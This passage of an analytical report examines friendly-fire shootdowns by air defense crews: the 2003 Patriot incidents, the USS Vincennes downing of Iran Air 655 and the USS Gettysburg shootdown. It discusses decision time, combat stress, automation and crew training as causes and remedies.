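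A simple count might work better in that situation. The carrier's crew knows how many aircraft have launched and how many have landed. If the cruiser's crew had been required to check with the carrier how many were still airborne before assuming that no friendly aircraft were, they could easily have disproved the belief that everyone was back. The same number could go into the handover between watches, next to the list of faulty equipment. This suggestion is based on one accident, but it would add another message to circuits where some messages were already going unanswered.

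### The Army's new command network

The Army's largest attempt to fix the problem is the Integrated Battle Command System, or IBCS. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, it connects Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and the smaller Sentinel surveillance radars over one network, and soldiers in operations centers monitor the combined picture and direct engagements. A battery can then use data from other radars as well as its own. In 2003, a crew using IBCS might have noticed that no other radar was tracking the false missile.

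IBCS did well in its publicized tests in 2025. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) reports that an August test with Northrop Grumman's production hardware succeeded, and that all 32 flight tests since 2015 have been successful. On 2 October, an Army battalion used IBCS in another test at White Sands, New Mexico (Pierce, 2025, *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*). According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the soldiers destroyed both targets with the first interceptor fired at each. Defense Daily's *Army Uses IBCS To Help Defeat Cruise Missile Threats In Key Operational Test* says the targets were cruise missiles and the test was the culmination of the program's follow-on testing.

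A perfect score in 32 tests is not conclusive, because a system that failed 9 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all if the tests were independent. The tests are also the wrong kind of evidence for whether the system labels friendly aircraft correctly. Hitting two cruise missiles on a test range shows that the network can pass accurate data to a launcher, but Patriot's interceptors also hit their targets in 2003, including the two that were friendly aircraft. If wrong labels occur once in many thousands of friendly flights, a few dozen tests would almost certainly not produce one.

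The independent assessment is mostly classified, including DOT&E's March 2023 report on the system's initial operational test. DOT&E's ratings had not changed by the end of fiscal year 2024, when it was still asking the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections. The follow-on testing was supposed to check those corrections, but it isn't clear from two successful intercepts whether it did.

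DOT&E also wanted better simulations. It judged a November 2023 test campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the simulation tools for the Army's new radar were immature. Simulation matters for friendly fire because the Army can't fly 41,000 sorties over a test range, so it will have to simulate most of the crowded airspace in which the mistakes occur.

By October 2026 the system was in full-rate production, operational in Poland and fielded for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to a company announcement in Eurasia Review, *Northrop Grumman Selected To Build New Variant*. Northrop Grumman is also building two prototypes of an expandable van with six operator workstations and four staff stations, while a Patriot van has two engagement consoles. Even so, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* listed better command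 among the Army's unmet needs in August 2026, during what it called the largest air and missile defense fight in US history.

A shared picture can also spread a mistake. If one radar's software labels a jet as a missile and the network passes on the label, ten operators may see the same symbol and each take the others' silence as agreement. To guard against this, the display would have to show how many radars detected the object independently and which of them supplied its identity. Crews would also need to practice working alone, because a network can fail during an attack. A test could cover both problems by flying several friendly aircraft with silent transponders through the defended area, cutting a data link midway, and counting how many of the aircraft the crews try to shoot down.

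## Little time to decide, under attack

A crew that thinks a missile is coming may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Even a calm crew can make only a few checks in that time, such as asking whether another radar sees the target or how many friendly jets are still airborne. The crew may also be frightened, which is a separate problem because danger can change what people notice and believe even when they have minutes to spare. A longer-range radar gives a crew more time, but it does little to help a sailor who misreads his screen because he is sure an attack has begun.

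### One minute or ten seconds?

The two main sources on the Tornado disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says it was about one minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that it was "less than 10 seconds."

The one-minute figure is better. It comes from a board that had the jet's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, and it refers to this crew's decision to engage. Hawley gives no source for his figure. He mentions it in passing while discussing how fast crews must decide on ballistic missiles, but the system had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

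The minute also fits better with the board's view that the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. A jet flying at 200 meters per second covers 12 kilometers in a minute, far enough for a change of path to show, but only two kilometers in ten seconds.

Still, Hawley had read documents from the classified inquiries, so he may have had a real measurement in mind. Neither source defines the interval, so the minute might, for example, start when the missile symbol first appeared and the ten seconds at some later step.

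### The time budget

A simple calculation shows what determines the length of the window. Suppose the system first classifies a target at range R, and the target flies straight at the battery at speed v. The crew must destroy it no nearer than range r, using an interceptor that flies at speed u. The target reaches r after (R − r)/v seconds, and the interceptor needs r/u seconds to get there, so the crew can wait for:

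decision time = (R − r)/v − r/u

For illustration, suppose R is 40 kilometers, r is 10 kilometers and u is 1,000 meters per second. A missile approaching at 800 meters per second takes 37.5 seconds to reach the 10-kilometer line. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so the crew has 27.5 seconds to decide. If an aircraft approaches at 200 meters per second, the crew has 140 seconds.

The formula leaves out the launcher's preparation time, assumes constant speeds and allows for only one shot. For the crew to have time to fire again after a miss, the first interceptor has to meet the target farther out, at r + vr/u, which is 18 kilometers for the missile and 12 for the aircraft.

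| | Missile at 800 m/s | Aircraft at 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 27.5 s | 140 s |
| Time kept for a second shot | 9.5 s | 128 s |
| Interceptor twice as fast | 32.5 s | 145 s |
| Classification at 60 km instead of 40 | 52.5 s | 240 s |
| Interception allowed at 5 km instead of 10 | 38.8 s | 170 s |

The second row helps explain why Patriot crews learned to engage early. Reserving time for a second shot takes about two thirds of the window against a fast missile but less than a tenth against an aircraft, so crews who fire early at aircraft out of habit give up far more time than a second shot requires.

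An aircraft wrongly labeled as a missile therefore also seems to leave the crew only as much time as a missile would. The aircraft in the example actually takes 140 seconds to become urgent. A crew that believes the label and keeps to the missile's deadline will fire within 27.5 seconds and lose nearly two minutes in which the label might have changed.

The time lost would usually be less than this, because the radar measures the target's real speed, and a jet has to fly somewhat like a missile to be labeled as one. But the label also shortens the time to decide by leading the crew to expect the target to keep coming. In 2003 it also triggered the self-defense rule, which let crews fire without calling headquarters first.

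The F/A-18 case is more extreme. In Hawley's later account the missile did not exist, so neither did the deadline.

### What danger does to attention

The best-documented case of a crew misjudging an aircraft in combat is the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by the cruiser USS Vincennes over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. The aircraft was an Iranian civilian airliner and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so this was not friendly fire. But the ship's Aegis combat system recorded its own data, so investigators could compare the system's data from each moment with what the sailors thought they had seen.

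The crew had far more time than a missile would have given them. The airliner approached at about 380 knots, just under 200 meters per second. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of the possible threat for about the last three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, thought that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was busy with the gunboats until the aircraft was about ten miles away.

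People under threat concentrate on what seems most urgent and miss things at the edges, which psychologists would call narrowed attention. In *Perceptual Narrowing During Simulated Pressure-Chamber Exposure* (1971), Weltman, Smith and Egstrom put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were undergoing a simulated dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never rose. The volunteers did a task in the center of their vision about as well as a comparison group but missed more lights at the edge. Both groups had the same amount of time, so the belief that they were in danger was probably enough to cause the difference.

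Several things could have narrowed the crew's attention on the Vincennes. One of the ship's two guns had fouled, so the ship was turning sharply at high speed to keep the other pointed at the boats. Equipment fell in the combat information center, and the lights in the large displays flickered. Rogers kept his display on the boats and relied on his officers for information about aircraft. The officer he trusted most for this also had to talk on a radio circuit, which investigators thought made it harder for that officer to assess the contact independently.

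The other effect is expectancy, the tendency to see what one expects. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman demonstrated it in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949) by briefly flashing playing cards, some in the wrong color, such as a black three of hearts. People needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick one. Many saw the black heart as an ordinary spade or red heart. These people were in no danger, so expectancy doesn't require fear, and combat contributes to it mainly by leading crews to expect an attack.

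The crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with US ships in April, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, during the gunfight, and headed toward the ship without answering radio warnings.

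Then an operator picked up a momentary reply in Mode II, a military IFF mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner's track, but the equipment's listening area didn't move with it and stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the center disputed the label.

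A recent warning does make an attack more likely, and a captain who ignored it would be careless, so the crew's expectation of an attack was not clearly irrational at first. The crew went wrong when sailors began reporting evidence that the ship's own data contradicted.

### "Scenario fulfillment" and its critics

In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending. The ship's data showed it climbing the whole time, from about 11,000 feet at 15 miles to nearly 13,000 at launch. The air warfare officer passed the report to Rogers without checking the readout on the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb.

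Investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps to explain the discrepancy. With this advice, the investigators concluded that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. They believed that the petty officer was so convinced he was watching an F-14 attack that he unconsciously made the evidence fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment." If they were right, the report that the aircraft was diving came from the crew's expectation of an attack, but the crew treated it as further evidence of one.

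The official conclusion was more cautious than the early coverage. Before the report came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* relayed a New York Times account that investigators attributed the error to the stress of being in combat for the first time. The medical team arrived after the formal hearing closed, so nobody tested its explanation there.

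Investigators also suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the petty officer may have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or confused the two columns on his display. General Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, exactly the rate someone would get by mistaking the range in miles for the altitude in thousands of feet. The petty officer also remembered the target as being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Both details fit a mix-up of range and altitude, but they don't explain why other sailors also remembered a descent.

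Some of those memories may have formed after the shot. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which investigators matched to the airliner's fall toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. He remembered a real number but got its timing wrong. Interviews held days later are therefore a poor guide to what people saw before the shot.

These explanations are partly compatible. A confused readout could have produced the first wrong report, and expectation could explain why nobody questioned it. There is better evidence for the second step, because the air warfare officer said he had "no reason to doubt" the sailors and had already decided that the aircraft was hostile.

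It is also uncertain whether the altitude reports determined the decision to fire. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal." According to the Department of Defense's account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive, given the remaining uncertainty and how little time was left. He also doubted that the F-14 label had changed the outcome, because without it the contact would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile."

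Later critics object to the emphasis on stress. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* points out that senior officers focused on the last five minutes and ignored why the ship was short of time. Rogers had been racing toward the gunboats for half an hour, and the ship's data show that they turned toward him only after he had permission to fire. The case study argues that a slower approach would have left more time to assess the boats and the air contacts.

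The case study also criticizes investigators for using "scenario fulfillment" to explain the false altitude reports without saying whether they believed the sailors who made them. An officer standing behind Rogers testified that he never saw any sign of a descent. The criticism is fair, because investigators chose an innocent explanation without publicly ruling out lying, but it doesn't show that anyone lied.

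The strongest evidence in the case study comes from the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and received virtually the same picture over a data link. Its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the contact was an F-14, but he judged it no threat because it was climbing, it was slow, it gave off no radar signals, and F-14s had never attacked ships in this way. He had the same label and much the same data, but his ship was not in a gunfight, and he reached a different conclusion.

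This comparison looks almost like an experiment on the effect of danger, though not a well-controlled one. According to the official inquiry, Carlson also considered how close the aircraft would pass to his own ship, and its course was taking it toward the Vincennes. The two captains also differed in temperament. Carlson had distrusted Rogers's aggressiveness before that day and later criticized him publicly, so his account isn't neutral.

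Carlson still didn't intervene. When he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, he wondered whether the more advanced cruiser had information he lacked. According to the case study, his own specialists recognized the airliner's civilian code at about the moment of launch, but the official inquiry records people aboard the Sides shouting about a commercial aircraft in the minute before. The warning never reached the Vincennes. Rogers had said he would fire when the airliner was 20 miles away, but he fired when it was 10 miles away. At that speed, the airliner covered the distance between the two points in about a minute and a half.

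### The Gettysburg's first week in the Red Sea

The Gettysburg's crew had some of the same reasons to expect an attack. TWZ reports that the shootdown happened seven days after the strike group entered the Red Sea. Air Force Times reports that the carrier arrived ten days before the shootdown, but also that the Gettysburg arrived on 18 December, four days after the carrier. That means the carrier arrived on 14 December, which supports the figure of seven days.

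The group had launched its first strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time, less than six and a half hours before the cruiser fired. The cruiser's crew therefore expected retaliation, and it came early. After several real drones and missiles, another unknown contact heading for the ships would have looked like another attack. Even the crew of the first jet initially thought the cruiser was firing at a drone.

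There are also signs of divided attention. Air Force Times lists "watchstanding distractions" among the causes, and TWZ reports confusion about what the cruiser was shooting at and conflicting instructions to aircrews from the carrier and the cruiser. But none of this measures stress, and a calm crew that believed every friendly aircraft had landed might also have fired. Because so many conclusions are blacked out, the case for combat stress on the Gettysburg rests mostly on the circumstances.

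Public accounts don't give the range at which the cruiser first marked the jets as "unknown," so nobody outside the Navy can work out how long the captain could have waited. If he believed they were cruise missiles, he would have thought he had only as much time as a cruise missile allows, even though the jets were slowing down to land on the carrier.

The evidence that stress contributed is even weaker for the Tornado shootdown. The RAF board listed eight groups of contributory factors, including the rules, the firing doctrine and the training, but not fear or stress. The Patriot crew may well have been afraid, since a missile seemed to be coming straight at them, but the published findings show only that they had little time to decide and had learned to decide as fast as possible.

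### Gaining seconds and using them

In the formula, the surest way to gain time is to classify the target farther out. Another 20 kilometers of distance adds 25 seconds against the missile and 100 against the aircraft, while doubling the interceptor's speed adds only five seconds against either. A radar on another ship or aircraft can provide the extra distance.

A better position can also give a crew more time to decide. Admiral Crowe noted that Aegis gives its operators more time because its radar has such a long range, but that a ship close to an enemy airfield loses much of this advantage. He attributed the problem to geography. Commanders choose where to send a ship, though, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute, Rogers's own decisions used up much of the time he had.

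Extra time doesn't help if the rules require a crew to fire at once. The RAF board found that the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles were "not robust enough" to prevent a crew from shooting at a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defense. A better rule could require the crew to wait until the last safe moment to launch, unless they need time for a second shot or several targets are arriving together. The computer already predicts where the interceptor will meet the target, so it could probably also display a countdown to the last safe moment to launch.

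The Vincennes case shows that waiting is not enough. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, and investigators praised him for it. Meanwhile, he received more reports from the same few people, and the reports got worse. Someone needed to use that time to check the altitude readout or ask the crew of the Sides what they saw. A rule should therefore specify which checks to make while waiting, starting with any that don't depend on the system's label.

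Rules can also leave crews less time to decide. Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a Navy training example in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. In it, a ship may warn an approaching aircraft only after the aircraft leaves its own country's airspace. Near a coast, the aircraft may be close enough to attack the ship by then. Inexperienced students often mishandled such situations.

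A crew can wait longer if a hit would do less harm. Decoy transmitters might draw an anti-radiation missile away from the radar, and earth walls or distance can protect people from one that gets through. Such protection makes a smaller r acceptable in the formula. Moving the line from 10 kilometers to 5 gives the crew 11 more seconds against the missile and 30 more against the aircraft.

In March 2003, an F-16 fired a missile that damaged a Patriot radar but hurt nobody, which gives some idea of what might have happened if a crew had waited too long to fire. That outcome was lucky, and one case doesn't prove that a battery can safely wait. A battery without its radar also can't protect the troops behind it, and a ship's crew can't move away from the target because they are aboard it.

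Crews could also rehearse the call to stop. The Navy has a code word for a possible friendly fire incident, "bittersweet," according to Air Force Times, but on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown it was too late to use it by the time commanders understood what was happening. The second jet was about a minute behind the first, so a useful call had to come within seconds. In a drill, anyone on the circuit could give the word without having to prove the case first, and the missile operators would have to repeat it and stop firing. The repetition matters because people on the cruiser ignored or didn't hear the calls that did come. Such a drill might also have helped Carlson, who had a doubt but no routine way to raise it. (A false call during a real attack could be very costly, so crews would have to practice resuming fire as well.)

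Some modest changes would address specific mistakes that the investigators traced, without requiring anyone to be calmer. The Vincennes's large displays could not show altitude, so Crowe suggested marking contacts on them as "ascending" or "descending." Investigators also wanted the IFF equipment to follow the selected track automatically, which would probably have prevented the false F-14 reply. Crowe wanted officers to confirm any important report that changes the crew's understanding of the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

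### What the Navy learned about stress training

The Vincennes investigators recommended research into how combat stress affects crews on ships like theirs. Johnston and Paris write that the Office of Naval Research began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program in response to two incidents. The Vincennes crew had shot down a civilian airliner, and the crew of the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend their ship against an Iraqi aircraft in 1987.

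TADMUS researchers first tested experienced officers in tense simulated scenarios near a coast. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, found that existing systems did not serve these officers well, and they built a prototype display to help. Other researchers worked on training. According to Johnston and Paris, experiments showed improvements from training for team leaders, training in critical thinking, and stress exposure training, in which people learn how stress affects them and then practice under it.

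According to Johnston and colleagues, the program had shown by 1999 that the display and the training each improved performance under stress, but the paper doesn't give the size of the gains. The researchers then planned to test the two together. Eight six-person teams would use the new display after about five and a half hours of training, and eight others would use an ordinary simulator. Each team would work through four 30-minute air defense scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Only four teams had finished when the paper was written, so it has no results from the comparison.

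With eight teams in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference. Even a good result wouldn't have shown how much of the effect came from the display and how much from the training. The researchers also struggled to get raters to agree on how well a team had performed. To fit the course into the time available, they gave priority to decision making and teamwork over stress management, which accounted for only 11 of the program's 77 learning objectives.

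The research supports giving crews realistic practice with heavy workloads, ambiguous contacts and little time. The Vincennes investigators had suggested similar practice in live exercises, with some of the incoming target drones flying like airliners and sending civilian IFF codes. A crew that had often seen suspicious contacts turn out to be harmless would presumably be less quick to expect an attack. The evidence on fear is much weaker, because the officers in the simulator knew that nothing was going to hit them.

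## Limited expertise and inadequate training

Stress training builds on skills that people already have, and the Army's board of inquiry doubted that the Patriot crews of 2003 were skilled enough. In its classified report, which Hawley quotes, the board called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard." Both the crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg lacked skills they turned out to need, even though the first had met the Army's requirements and the second had been through the Navy's main exercise for ships about to deploy.

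### Certified, proficient or expert

Certification is a formal record that a crew performed certain drills to the required standard on a particular date. Proficiency is how well the crew can do its normal work today. Expertise also includes the ability to handle situations the drills didn't cover.

A certified Patriot crew can carry out the steps of an engagement in the right order. A proficient crew can also do it at three in the morning with a crowded display and several people talking on the radio. An expert crew might notice that a supposed missile is following the route friendly jets have taken back to base all week, and hold fire to ask about it.

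A certificate is weak evidence of proficiency if the crew has barely practiced since earning it. Constant practice doesn't guarantee expertise either. The researchers Gary Klein and Linda Pierce coined the word "experiosclerosis" to describe crews that think they are ready for combat because they are good at their routines. Hawley calls such crews brittle, like Patriot's software.

A supervisor is useful only for catching the machine's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000. A crew that catches nine out of ten of these errors lets through one in 10,000. A crew that has practiced only on standard cases, which the computer already gets right, could have excellent drill scores but might catch only one error in ten, letting through nine in 10,000.

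### Why automation can demand more skill

According to Hawley, Patriot's developers assumed that crews would need less training because the system was automated. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this assumption often fails in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to write rules for and leave the rest to the operator, who then has harder problems to solve and less practice at solving them.

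A crew that identifies 1,000 tracks by hand might find that 990 are easy and ten are ambiguous. If a computer takes over the easy ones, the crew has 99 percent fewer tracks to identify, but all of them are difficult. The crew also no longer sees the easy cases that would have taught it what normal traffic looks like. The computer may even label an ambiguous track confidently instead of handing it over, so the crew has to find the hard cases as well as solve them.

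Automation requires more skill when people remain responsible for the machine's failures, as Patriot crews do when the system mislabels an aircraft. Crews don't need to know how to calculate the interceptor's steering corrections, because the computer does this and they aren't expected to step in if it makes a mistake.

Evaluations of other Army systems reached similar conclusions. Hawley cites a 2005 study of a brigade with networked vehicles, which found that the new command systems could hinder soldiers who weren't proficient with them. A year later, the Army's testers found no evidence that units could spare the time to train adequately on their digital command equipment.

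### What Patriot crews practiced

The Army's board complained that Patriot training emphasized "rote drills" at the expense of "high-level judgment." Hawley writes that units prepared for air battles much as they prepared to set up the equipment or pack it for a move. A fixed routine suits those jobs because the steps stay the same, but air battles vary. The Army evaluated crews only on whether they performed the drills satisfactorily, so commanders could not detect the problem from the scores. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the main purpose of the training was to certify crews for the unit's shift rotation.

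Drills are still useful because a crew facing a ballistic missile must carry out the steps without stopping to remember them. The nine successful engagements in 2003 suggest that Patriot crews could do this. People who know a routine well also have more attention for anything unusual. The board's criticism applies to training that teaches only the routine.

The choice of drills also mattered. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes a briefing that the Army's lessons-learned center wrote before the investigators had reported. According to the briefing, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied."

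This emphasis on ballistic missiles followed the experience of 1991. It suited the enemy's weapons in 2003 fairly well, but not the airspace, which was full of friendly jets. Practice against ballistic missiles also teaches habits that are dangerous with aircraft. When the target is a missile, the system's label is usually right, time is short and few friendly objects descend that fast, so a crew learns to accept the label and act. With an aircraft, the crew has to spend most of its effort working out whose it is.

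The briefing is valuable because it comes from a source other than Hawley, who supplied most of the public information about Patriot training, including the board's words. It explains the Tornado's loss better than the F/A-18's. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case was dealing with a supposed ballistic missile, the kind of threat the Army had emphasized. His mistake concerned the new standby procedure, which no school could have drilled him on. Someone who thoroughly understood the automatic mode might still have worked out the consequence, and the Army needs expertise for such cases.

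### "Fully trained" to a limited standard

According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, which seems at first to contradict the Army's finding. However, the board also found that their training had paid little attention to false alarms.

Both findings can be true, because "fully trained" means the crew met the Army's standard, while "limited" is a judgment on the standard itself. A crew could complete every required lesson and score perfectly without ever seeing a friendly jet labeled as a missile. To such a crew, the display in the Kuwait incident would have looked like a typical missile attack, and their training called for firing.

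Because the crew had met the training standard, another crew with the same training might well have fired too. The Army therefore had to change the course, rather than repeat the same instruction or replace the crew, as it could have done if they had fallen short of the standard.

### Inexperienced crews and short tours

Hawley also faults the Army for tending to put inexperienced people at the key consoles in the battery's van and at battalion headquarters. According to his 2017 paper, the Army made this worse after the 1991 war by reducing its crews' experience level and training. The public accounts don't include how long the people involved in the two shootdowns had served at their consoles, so there is better evidence that inexperience was a problem across the force than that it caused either shootdown.

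Soldiers often left the job after they became good at it. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley described Patriot units as "very turbulent places" because of two ongoing wars, routine moves and the Army's personnel system. He estimated that reaching even journeyman level, meaning competent but not yet expert, took several years of full-time work.

A simple model shows why tour length matters so much. If an operator needs L months to become proficient and stays at the console for T months, and the unit replaces people at a steady rate, the share of operators who are proficient at any moment is:

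proficient share = (T − L)/T

This applies when T is longer than L. Otherwise the share is zero, because everyone leaves before becoming proficient. The figures below are invented, and the middle column assumes units pair operators at random.

| Time at the console | Proficient, if learning takes 24 months | Crews with two proficient operators | Proficient, if learning takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
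| 18 months | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 36 months | 33% | 11% | 67% |
| 48 months | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 60 months | 60% | 36% | 80% |

If operators serve three-year tours and take two years to become proficient, a third of them are proficient at any time, and only one in nine randomly paired two-person crews has two proficient operators. Extending the tour by a year raises the proficient share to 50 percent, while training that halves the learning time raises it to 67 percent. Once half the operators are proficient, a unit can put one in every crew to help the other learn. The model leaves out skills that fade and soldiers who return for a second tour, but it shows why better courses achieve little if people move on as soon as they finish learning.

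### The software test of 2006

The Army had a chance to apply these lessons when it prepared a unit to test PDB-6, the software update meant to correct faults exposed by the war. Hawley and his colleagues watched the preparation from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews didn't reach their performance goals. The instructors used unsuitable methods, applied low standards, gave poor feedback afterward and spent too little time on air battles, the unit's main task in the test.

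The simulated fratricides that followed resembled those of 2003, and Hawley attributed them to many of the same human errors. They are good evidence that completing a course doesn't make a crew ready.

The crews' poor training made the test results hard to interpret. The testers worsened the problem by rewriting the script to work around the crews' weaknesses, which kept the test going but removed some of the situations it should have covered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, calls an event like this a "hollow test" because it meets the requirement to hold a test but reveals little about the system.

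The Army's rules also made it easier to fix problems with equipment than problems with training. When a test exposes a fault in the equipment, the program manager has to produce a plan to fix it, and the independent evaluator checks on progress. The evaluator of PDB-6 concluded that he had no such authority over the commands responsible for schools and units. He could tell them about the poor training, but they didn't have to answer. This helps explain why the same weakness appeared in test after test. By 2011 the Pentagon's testing director, J. Michael Gilmore, was reporting that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided (quoted by Hawley in the Armed Forces Journal).

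### How the Gettysburg prepared

On 23 August 2024, only four months before the shootdown, the Gettysburg's strike group completed a multi-week exercise involving about 10,000 sailors, according to *Harry S. Truman CSG Completes Joint Force's Most Complex Training Event* (Dedmon, 2024). The exercise tests whether a carrier, its aircraft and its escorts can fight as one force, and the trainers use it to recommend whether the Navy should certify the group for deployment. The group's commander, Rear Admiral Sean Bailey, said he was "impressed with how well our team came together."

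But a Truman strike group official later told investigators that he or she would have liked the ships' earlier group sail, where they practiced together, to be "longer than two days," Air Force Times reports. The official complained that the group had worked through a list of tasks without time to find out what didn't work and try something else. In Carrier Strike Group 4's *Everyone Fights*, a Navy publication of a kind that rarely airs complaints, a captain in another carrier's strike group said that their group sail had let them begin turning observations into lessons. The Truman group seems to have skipped that step.

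The ships then spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, according to Air Force Times, and were apart for 38 of the 45 days before the shootdown. The cruiser rejoined the group on 18 December, so three or four of their seven days together probably fell in the last week, leaving only three or four in the six weeks before that.

It is hard to tell how much this separation contributed. More practice together might have taught the cruiser's crew how the carrier changed its jets' missions and reported landings. But TWZ reports that the investigators also criticized the proficiency of watchstanders on the cruiser and across the force. A ship can practice some of the skills involved, such as reading IFF displays and handing over a watch, without the carrier nearby.

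The Navy's account also differs from the Patriot cases, in which crews mostly followed their drills but the drills didn't suit the situation. A Navy officer told TWZ that key members of the Gettysburg's crew failed to carry out steps that would have prevented the shots, though the public version of the investigation doesn't identify those steps. If the officer is right, the cruiser's crew had suitable procedures but didn't follow them, so more drilling could be part of the answer there.

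### Practice on hard cases

Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article recommends deliberate practice, in which an instructor picks a specific weakness, sets tasks just beyond the trainee's ability, gives immediate feedback and repeats the tasks with variations. For example, a Patriot instructor might run ten versions of a scenario in which a lone object descends toward the radar without an IFF reply. The object would be a jet in some versions and a missile in others. After each one, the crew would explain its decision and learn what the object really was.

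The best-known evidence comes from a study of violin students in Berlin, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), by K. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. The best students had practiced alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for future music teachers. The students estimated these hours from memory, and talent may lead children to practice more.

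Later research found that practice was more weakly linked to performance outside music and games. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014). Differences in practice explained 26 percent of the variation in performance in games and 21 percent in music, but less than 1 percent in professions. Practice also explained less in unpredictable activities, and air defense is unpredictable. Few of the studies covered professions, and the number of hours practiced is a poor measure of how well people used them. Still, the results are a reason not to expect much from just adding hours to a Patriot course.

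In the one demonstration with Patriot soldiers, Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school built a course with stand-alone simulators, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors, and tried it on members of an operational unit. Hawley reports that the course performed well and that participants liked it. But he gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, and his team was judging a course it had helped design. The demonstration shows that the Army could run such a course, but not how many wrong shots it would prevent.

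Patriot units gained the right to acquire the simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. Even where good equipment was available, crews often needed remedial lessons before they could use a facility built for advanced practice with the full chain of command.

The Defense Science Board recommended in 2004 that simulations include surprises, which are meant to keep the hard cases from becoming routine drills. If every course includes the returning jet with a dead transponder, trainees will learn to recognize that exercise. They may do no better when the system gives the same label to a damaged drone or an airliner. Instructors therefore need to vary the cases and save some for the final assessment.

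One or two hard cases are not enough to assess a crew. A crew that gets a quarter of hard cases wrong has a 24 percent chance of passing five without a mistake and a 6 percent chance of passing ten. A commander would learn far more from ten varied cases than from another perfect run through the standard engagement, though the ten cases would take more of the unit's time.

Over his career, Hawley grew more concerned about the limits of training. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He thought people were so poor at staying alert for long periods and stepping in at the right moment that it might be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. He still called for more expertise, but he did not claim that better training would solve the problem.

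### Learning to challenge the captain

A sailor's doubts can't help unless they reach the person who gives the order. Investigators criticized the Gettysburg's crew partly for not voicing concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

Airlines have the most experience with this kind of training. After several crashes in which junior crew members failed to press their concerns, airlines introduced crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and challenge one another. Eduardo Salas and three colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved differently in the cockpit or simulator. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the courses had made flying safer, partly because crashes are rare.

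For a ship, the exercise could start with a captain about to fire at a contact that one sailor has reason to think is friendly. The sailor would have to name the contact, give the evidence and ask for a specific action, such as "hold fire." The captain would have to practice answering the challenge before going on, because an assertive subordinate is not always enough. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody followed up on the suggestion.

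### What the services have changed

The Navy began changing its training within weeks of the Gettysburg shootdown. *Navy Leaders Say Faster Training Is Key Lesson Learned* (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, the Navy's top aviation officer, said in January 2025 that the Navy had already held a "big debrief" and wasn't waiting for the formal investigations. The 15 training initiatives that followed come under the center that teaches tactics to surface ships, according to TWZ. The official who announced them did not list them, so outsiders can't tell whether they include longer group sails, practice in challenging a captain or retraining for ships that rejoin a group after weeks away.

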